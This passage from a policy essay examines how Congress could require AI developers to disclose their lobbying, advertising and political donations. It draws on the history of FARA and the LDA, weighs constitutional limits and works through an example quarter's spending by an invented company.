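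Size could mean revenue or the scale of the models. California's SB 53 uses both. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is easy to check, but a start-up can raise billions from investors and train a powerful model before it sells anything. A computing threshold covers the start-up, but it may miss a later model that better methods allow developers to train with less computing. Covering any company that meets either test would be safer.

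Neither test covers some of the biggest spenders. Nvidia makes chips, Andreessen Horowitz invests, and four individuals gave nearly all of Leading the Future's recorded money. Congress could instead cover any company that spends, say, $1 million a quarter on influencing AI policy. But each company would decide which of its spending counted, and the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) used similar discretion to avoid registering for 29 years. A rule that named developers, chip makers and their large investors would be harder to avoid, though clumsier to write.

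### Positions, officials and payments

The company would mark each bill or regulation "support", "oppose" or "seeking changes" and attach any wording it had proposed to officials. The attachment would be more informative than the mark, because a cautious lawyer could choose "seeking changes" every time. If the proposed wording had been on file for SB 53, readers could have compared the September edits with what each company had asked for. Experience with the old form also suggests that somebody must check the answers. The House Judiciary Committee noted in 1995 that only 32% of the reports GAO examined gave bill titles and numbers, which the 1946 Act required.

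The company would also report each arranged conversation with an official about AI policy, with the date, the subject and the names on both sides. Lobbyists for foreign governments already do this under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). *Registrants Political Activities as of 10/21/2025* (2025), a list of their contacts, shows that Ed Royce, a former congressman who lobbies for Bahrain's embassy, telephoned the chief of staff of Representative Rich McCormick about the annual defence bill on 27 August 2025 and visited the next day. An LD-2 covering the same two contacts would identify who was contacted only as the House of Representatives. The AI rule would have to cover career officials as well.

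Finally, the company would list its spending on its own advertising about AI policy and every payment of $10,000 or more to a trade association, nonprofit, think tank or political committee that tries to influence AI policy or elections. This would cover the money that *Harriss* and the LDA both left out. Existing laws mostly require the group that receives the money to report it, and many nonprofits don't have to report publicly. If the payer reports, the nonprofit files nothing and can keep its other donors private, unless they are developers too. Anthropic would have had to report its gifts to Public First Action, which it announced voluntarily.

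### What FARA shows about contracts and inspections

FARA is the best American test of whether filed contracts and inspections work. Anyone who does political work in the United States for a foreign government, party or company must register with the Justice Department within ten days, unless an exemption applies. The agent files a copy of the contract, reports money and activities every six months, and keeps records for three years after the work ends. The department's FARA Unit can inspect those records. Its staff also check LDA filings, typically once a month, for people who should have registered as foreign agents.

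Inspections can find omissions that the filed forms don't reveal. Around 1990, Justice Department inspectors found that a registrant had left out meetings with dozens of federal officials, including the Secretary of Commerce and several members of Congress, although its own billing records listed the meetings. It had also failed to disclose almost $200,000 in income and expenses. The department only asked it to correct the filing. Inspections had also become rare by then. The department carried out 166 in a year and a half in the mid-1970s and only four in 1990.

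The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, in *Audit of the National Security Division’s Enforcement and Administration* (2016), found that the department had brought only seven criminal cases under FARA between 1966 and 2015 and had not sought a civil injunction since 1991. Auditors tested 78 registrants and found that 62% of first registrations were late and that half of the registrants had filed at least one follow-up statement late. They chose registrants that looked risky, so the rates for all registrants may be lower. According to LexBlog, the department replied that the law set no penalty for late filing and that at least half of the late documents had arrived within 30 days.

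The unit had eight employees and could not make anyone hand over information before registering. Over ten years it wrote to about 130 people and organisations that might have a duty to register, and found that 38 did. No one does this much under the LDA, but recipients could refuse to cooperate. The department told AJ+, an American affiliate of Al Jazeera, to register within 30 days. AJ+ still had not registered 1,879 days later, according to *FARA Enforcement Update 2025* (FARA.us, 2025).

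The LDA may also have drawn people away from FARA. Active FARA registrations fell from 916 in 1987 to 360 at the end of 2014. FARA Unit staff attributed the drop to new filing fees and to the 1995 law, which lets lobbyists for foreign companies file the lighter LDA form instead. The auditors could not confirm either cause, but the lighter form gives lobbyists an obvious incentive to use it. An AI developer should not be able to satisfy a stricter rule by filing an LD-2.

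Prosecutors used FARA more after the 2016 audit, then largely stopped. *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026), an annual review by the law firm Saul Ewing, describes a February 2025 memo in which Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges to conduct resembling espionage. The firm found no significant new prosecutions in 2025. Bondi could make this change by memo because the Justice Department both runs the register and decides whom to charge.

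In 2022 the Justice Department sued Steve Wynn, a casino developer, to make him register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act for work it said he had done for China in 2017. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2024 that the duty to register ends when the work does. An agent can therefore avoid disclosure by staying silent until the job is over, unless prosecutors bring criminal charges within five years. A rule for AI developers should state that a company must still file reports for past quarters after it stops lobbying.

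FARA filings are also hard to analyse. In *Data, Disclosure, and Discrepancies*, a Texas A&M student project, Anderson, Blahuta and colleagues (2025) compared two descriptions that registrants give of their work. They found 9,355 entries where the word "lobbying" appeared in one description but not the other. They suspected evasion, but a free-text form would produce the same result. They recommended that the government align the reporting rules for FARA and the LDA and run the two registers together.

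### An auditor with a list

Companies that fail to file would be easier to find than the missing filers under the 1946 Act if the duty depended on a company's size. An official could list every developer above a revenue or computing threshold, but nobody can list every employee who spends 20% of her time lobbying. The list would probably contain a few dozen companies, so a missing report would be obvious. The auditor could also examine every company every year, whereas a typical LDA report has a one in 700 chance of being in GAO's sample.

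To check the reports, the auditor would need contracts, payment records, executives' calendars and staff time records, which the company would have to keep for several years. The auditor could also ask the officials named in meeting reports to confirm them, as Canada's commissioner does. If a company had not filed, the auditor would need the power to demand documents to find out whether it should have filed. The FARA Unit has asked Congress for that power. The Justice Department's inspector general agreed that it could be useful but wanted controls on how the department used it.

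Socolar told senators in 1991 that Congress could not expect full compliance "on a self-policing basis". He said that if the Clerk and the Secretary were the wrong people to examine lobbyists' records, perhaps the executive branch should run the register. The Supreme Court ruled in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that officials whom Congress appoints cannot enforce federal law, and in 1986 it applied a similar rule to the head of GAO, whom Congress can remove. So GAO could audit AI developers and publish its findings, but another body would have to impose the fines.

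The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is one candidate to enforce the rule. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a Senate measure under which the FTC would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. But President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in 2025, and an agency that one party controls could choose whose calendars to inspect. If GAO audited every company on the list by the same method each year, the enforcing agency would have less freedom to pick targets.

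Federal law already has models for the fines. A 1989 law, the Byrd Amendment, required companies seeking federal contracts, grants or loans to disclose their lobbying payments, with civil penalties of $10,000 to $100,000 for not filing. Another 1989 law, which covered attempts to influence the Department of Housing and Urban Development, set a maximum fine of $10,000 or the amount paid to the consultant, whichever was greater.

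Congress could also make the fine increase with delay. Suppose it were 0.5% of the unreported sum for each day the report was late, up to the full sum. A developer that left out a $5 million payment for 90 days would owe $2.25 million, and one that left out $20,000 would owe $9,000. The LDA's maximum fine of $200,000 is 4% of the larger payment.

FARA Unit staff twice sought the power to impose civil fines in the 1990s and failed. By 2016 they no longer wanted it, because they thought fines might discourage late filers from coming forward. Lower fines for companies that correct their own reports would address most of that concern. The inspector general later told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Congress might consider fines for late or incomplete registrations, but that their effect would depend on whether the department used them.

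### One quarter under three laws

Suppose the invented AI developer has grown and now employs five lobbyists. Suppose also that it holds no federal contracts, because federal contractors may not give to super PACs. In one quarter of an election year, it spends $11.7 million on influence. The table shows, in millions of dollars, how much of each payment the public could trace to the company.

| | Cost | 1946 Act after *Harriss* | LDA and election law | Company rule |
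|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five staff lobbyists | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Time of executives and other staff | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Trade association dues | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Its own advertisements against a safety bill | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Gift to a 501(c)(4) that advertises on AI policy | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Gift to a super PAC | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **11.7** | **0.8 (7%)** | **3.4 (29%)** | **11.7 (100%)** |
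| Side taken on each bill | | Three lobbyists' forms | No | Yes |
| Officials met | | No | No | Yes |

Under the 1946 Act, the developer would report nothing, because it spends its own revenue. Three of the five lobbyists meet members of Congress, so each would file a form showing $200,000 in pay and expenses. The other two deal only with aides and, on the usual reading of *Harriss*, would not register. The trade association uses 40% of its dues for direct contact with Congress. If that is one of its main purposes, it would have to name the developer as a contributor of $200,000.

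Under the LDA, the report would also cover the aides and the executives' time. The company would report a single figure of $1.4 million beside five names, and a reader could not tell that $200,000 of it had gone to an association. The super PAC would name the company as the source of the $2 million. The public would learn nothing about the advertisements or the gift to the nonprofit, which together make up more than two-thirds of the quarter's spending. If the company used the tax definition instead, its reported total could rise to about $4.4 million, but the report would not show that most of it paid for advertising.

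The 100% in the last column assumes that the company reports honestly and pays directly. The nonprofit might pass $1 million on to another group, and the developer's report would show only the first payment. Karen, the chief executive, might give $2 million of her own money. Election law would require the super PAC to disclose her name if she gave it the money, but no law would require the nonprofit to do so. A company that wanted to avoid the rule would have reason to raise its executives' pay so that they could give instead. Congress could reduce this incentive by requiring companies to report their senior executives' political gifts, but that would cover private citizens' donations and be much harder to defend in court.

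### What Congress has considered

The disclosure bills that have advanced furthest in the 2025–26 Congress concern foreign influence. *Senate Advances Bills to Broaden Foreign Agent Disclosures in Lobbying Reports* (Kelner, 2026) describes two that the Senate passed shortly before the end of 2025. One would require registrants to name any foreign government or party that helps plan their lobbying, even if it pays nothing. The other would require them to say whether they were using LDA registration to avoid FARA. The Senate had passed both bills in each of the previous two Congresses. By January 2026, no House committee had acted on either.

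The PAID OFF Act would end FARA exemptions for people working for the governments of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, or for related companies. Republicans and Democrats sponsored it, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved it in June 2026. IANS's *US Senate advances bill to counter foreign influence, hidden lobbying* (2026) reports that it would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. A lobbyist for an AI company with close ties to the Chinese government would probably have to file contracts and lists of meetings, while a lobbyist for OpenAI would still file an LD-2.

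In April 2026, the Senate also unanimously passed a limit on conduct, the CLEAR Path Act. It would bar some former officials from lobbying for certain countries, according to *Cornyn, Colleagues Bill to Mitigate Foreign Influence on U.S. Policymaking Passes Senate* (2026), from Senator John Cornyn's office.

Bills about domestic political money divide the parties. The U.S. Congress' *DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (2026) would require companies, unions, nonprofits and super PACs to report within 24 hours of spending more than $10,000 on campaigns in an election cycle, and would require advertisements to name their largest donors. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, sponsored it. His text, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), describes a scheme, uncovered only through a newspaper investigation, in which a consultant offered to move a foreign national's $2 million to a super PAC through his own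 company and two 501(c)(4) organisations.

Republican senators filibustered earlier versions of the DISCLOSE Act in 2010, 2012 and 2022. The American Civil Liberties Union and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which disagree on most issues, both opposed the 2010 bill. But Republicans support naming some donors. *House Republicans target tax-exempt groups with latest bills* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the House Ways and Means Committee took up bills in July 2026 that would require tax-exempt groups to disclose money from abroad.

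The DISCLOSE Act would help voters trace money like the $15.4 million that Public First Action gave to the super PAC supporting Bores. It would do much less about Build American AI's policy advertisements, which mention no candidate, and it would not change the LD-2.

Congress has been more willing to ask AI companies about their products than about their political activity. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would require the companies that make the largest models to publish information about how they train them. Such a bill would have to define which companies it covers, and a lobbying rule could use the same definition.

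### Investors, watchdogs and researchers

Shareholders can ask for disclosure without waiting for Congress. In resolutions like the one filed at Nvidia, they usually ask a company to publish its payments for direct and grassroots lobbying, including payments through trade associations, with each recipient and amount. In 2021 ExxonMobil shareholders voted by a majority for a report on lobbying, against the board's advice. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so no resolution can pass without his support.

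The Campaign Legal Center notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are moving towards selling shares to the public. Their investors may then file resolutions too, but resolutions are normally advisory, and companies can fight to keep them off the ballot. A general rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would work better. In 2011 a group of law professors asked the SEC to make listed companies disclose political spending. Supporters sent more than a million comments, but from December 2015 Republicans in Congress used annual spending bills to stop the agency from finishing such a rule.

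The Campaign Legal Center wants better enforcement of the ban on coordination between candidates and outside groups, and rules that make election money easier to trace. It thinks these changes would not be enough, and argues for overturning the legal framework that allows unlimited election spending.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how industry might capture AI regulation. Fifteen named agenda-setting, which means shaping the subjects officials consider, and 13 named advocacy. The paper recommends more transparency, technical expertise inside government, independent funding for AI research and better access to policymakers for civil society. The interviews are evidence of experts' concerns but don't measure how much influence companies have. They suggest that a register of meetings would miss part of the problem, since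 a company that has shaped an official's view of AI over several years may not need to mention a bill in a meeting.

### Would the courts allow it?

The Supreme Court has generally upheld disclosure while striking down limits. In *Buckley* it struck down caps on campaign spending but upheld reporting requirements because they showed voters where money came from, deterred corruption and helped to enforce the limits it left in place. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) the Court allowed corporations to spend on elections, but eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure, even for advertisements that mentioned a candidate without urging a vote. Justice Anthony Kennedy cited *Harriss* to show that Congress may require lobbyists to register even though it cannot ban lobbying.

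NAM, which had challenged the 1946 Act, sued again in 2008 over the new duty to name members that actively take part in an association's lobbying. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. Taylor* (2009), a federal appeals court upheld the duty. It assumed that the strictest constitutional test applied and found that the law passed it. Rules on staff lobbyists, executives' meetings and payments for a trade association's lobbying are therefore fairly likely to survive a constitutional challenge, and so is disclosure of gifts to super PACs.

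Requirements to disclose policy advertisements and gifts to nonprofits are more vulnerable to legal challenge, because these activities involve neither a candidate nor direct contact with an official. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down, 6–3, a California rule requiring charities to give the state attorney general the names of their major donors. The lists were supposed to be confidential, but the state had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of them online. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that California had collected names from tens of thousands of charities and seldom used them in investigations. He said a disclosure law must be narrowly tailored to the government's interest but need not be the least restrictive option.

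Supporters of an AI rule can reply that it is far narrower, since it would cover only a few dozen large companies, one subject and the companies' own payments. It would not require any charity to hand over a donor list. Federal appeals courts have also upheld state laws that covered grassroots lobbying, in a 1985 case about the National Rifle Association's letters to its Minnesota members and a 1996 case about Florida's lobbyists.

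But a report of a payment reveals the link between a company and a group whichever of them files it, and these reports would be public, unlike California's. The government would also need a reason for collecting the information that goes beyond its interest in elections and direct lobbying. Congress could argue that members need to know who is paying to prompt the calls they receive, an interest that the Court recognised in 1954. That argument covers an advertisement that asks viewers to call a senator. It covers a grant to a think tank much less well, and a court might well strike down that part. Congress should therefore write each duty as a separate section, so that the others survive if a court strikes one down.

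Requiring a company to state its position raises a separate problem, because the government would be compelling it to speak. The 1946 Act already required individual lobbyists to state their positions, and the Court upheld that Act in *Harriss*. Requiring a company to attach its proposed wording is easier to defend, since the company has already sent that wording to an official.

### One industry and its opponents

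AI companies could fairly ask why a developer should report more than an oil or drug company. Congress has regulated lobbying by particular industries before, starting with utilities in 1935 and shipping in 1936, when it had evidence about those industries. For AI, Congress could point to how much the companies now spend on lobbying and to their unusual technical knowledge, which officials depend on when they write the rules.

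Those early laws also show the risk of regulating lobbyists under separate statutes. By 1995 some lobbyists had to register under two or three of them and others under none, and the House Judiciary Committee wanted one uniform law to replace the "patchwork". A rule for developers would also show only one side of many disputes. The Motion Picture Association and the record companies, which lobby against AI developers over copyright, would go on filing the ordinary LD-2, so a reader would see every meeting OpenAI held about a bill and none held by its opponents. In his *Citizens United* opinion, Justice Kennedy objected to laws that restrict some speakers and not others, and a judge might extend that objection to a disclosure law aimed at one industry.

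The fairest answer would be to apply the same rule to every company above a certain size, whatever it sells. This would remove the complaint about discrimination but give every large company a reason to oppose the bill. Congress might reasonably start with AI developers and set a date to extend or end the rule. The five-year limit in the PAID OFF Act shows that senators will accept that approach.

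Small groups would have less to fear from this rule than from the grassroots provisions that Congress dropped in 1994 and 2007. A church, a parents' group or a safety campaign with three employees would not be a developer, so it would file nothing and keep no time records. The rule would still affect some critics of the industry. If a university laboratory or safety nonprofit accepted $10,000 from a developer, the payment would be published, and opponents could use it to dismiss the group's work. That might discourage some grants. But officials who rely on a group's advice about AI have good reason to want to know that a developer funds it.

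A greater danger to critics is that an administration might use a disclosure law against them. In September 2025 President Trump told the FBI's terrorism task forces to investigate FARA matters as part of a strategy against political disruption. In a May 2026 review, Saul Ewing found no prosecutions under that policy but expected more scrutiny of think tanks and other nonprofits. An AI rule should therefore give the auditor power over developers' records only, even though this would make it harder to trace money beyond its first recipient.

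### Harassment and retaliation

Donors to unpopular causes sometimes face threats. In *Buckley*, the Court said a minor party could claim an exemption if it showed a reasonable probability that disclosure would bring threats, harassment or reprisals. In 1982 it granted one to the Socialist Workers Party. NAM warned in 2008 that activists might boycott or attack companies named in lobbying reports. The appeals court was not persuaded, partly because NAM already published the names of its board members.

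An AI developer would struggle to qualify for such an exemption because it has lawyers and security staff, and the public already knows what it makes. The individuals named in its reports are more vulnerable. Justice Clarence Thomas, the only justice who voted against disclosure in *Citizens United*, described how activists had used public records to target donors to a California campaign against same-sex marriage. Meeting reports should name the senior people on each side, and the auditor could hold the names of junior staff privately.

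Companies also have reason to fear the government. Anthropic has been in dispute with the Pentagon, and the Commerce Department put export controls on it in 2026. A company in that position might not want the White House to read which senators it had asked for help a month earlier. Faster reports are more useful to voters, but also to hostile officials. An exemption for companies in dispute with an agency would be easy to abuse. Letting them report their meetings with senators a quarter late might be acceptable, if they had already given the auditor the details.

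### Publicity and influence

Left-wing critics say disclosure lets companies buy influence as long as they file the paperwork. New York's lobbying reports showed who was working against the RAISE Act, but the governor still weakened the bill. The company rule would not have stopped the invented developer from spending $11.7 million.

Defenders of the rule can cite the staff pressure that led OpenAI's Greg Brockman to drop a second gift. They can also cite the comparison of American states, which linked stricter lobbying laws with policy that reflected the opinions of rich and poor more equally. Neither is strong enough evidence for them to promise that publicity would change what AI companies get from government.

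Publicity might even strengthen the largest companies. A legislator who reads that a developer spent millions against one candidate may decide not to write an AI bill, and such spending deters more legislators when it is public. Leading the Future, for example, campaigned openly against Bores.

Disclosure works best when the people who read the reports can act on them, such as a senator who has not yet voted, a reporter, a rival company or an employee. A monthly report of meetings and proposed wording could reach these readers while a bill is still in committee. If Congress also wants to reduce the companies' spending, it would need to set limits. The Supreme Court allows few limits on independent election spending, and no limit applies to the amount a company spends on lobbying.
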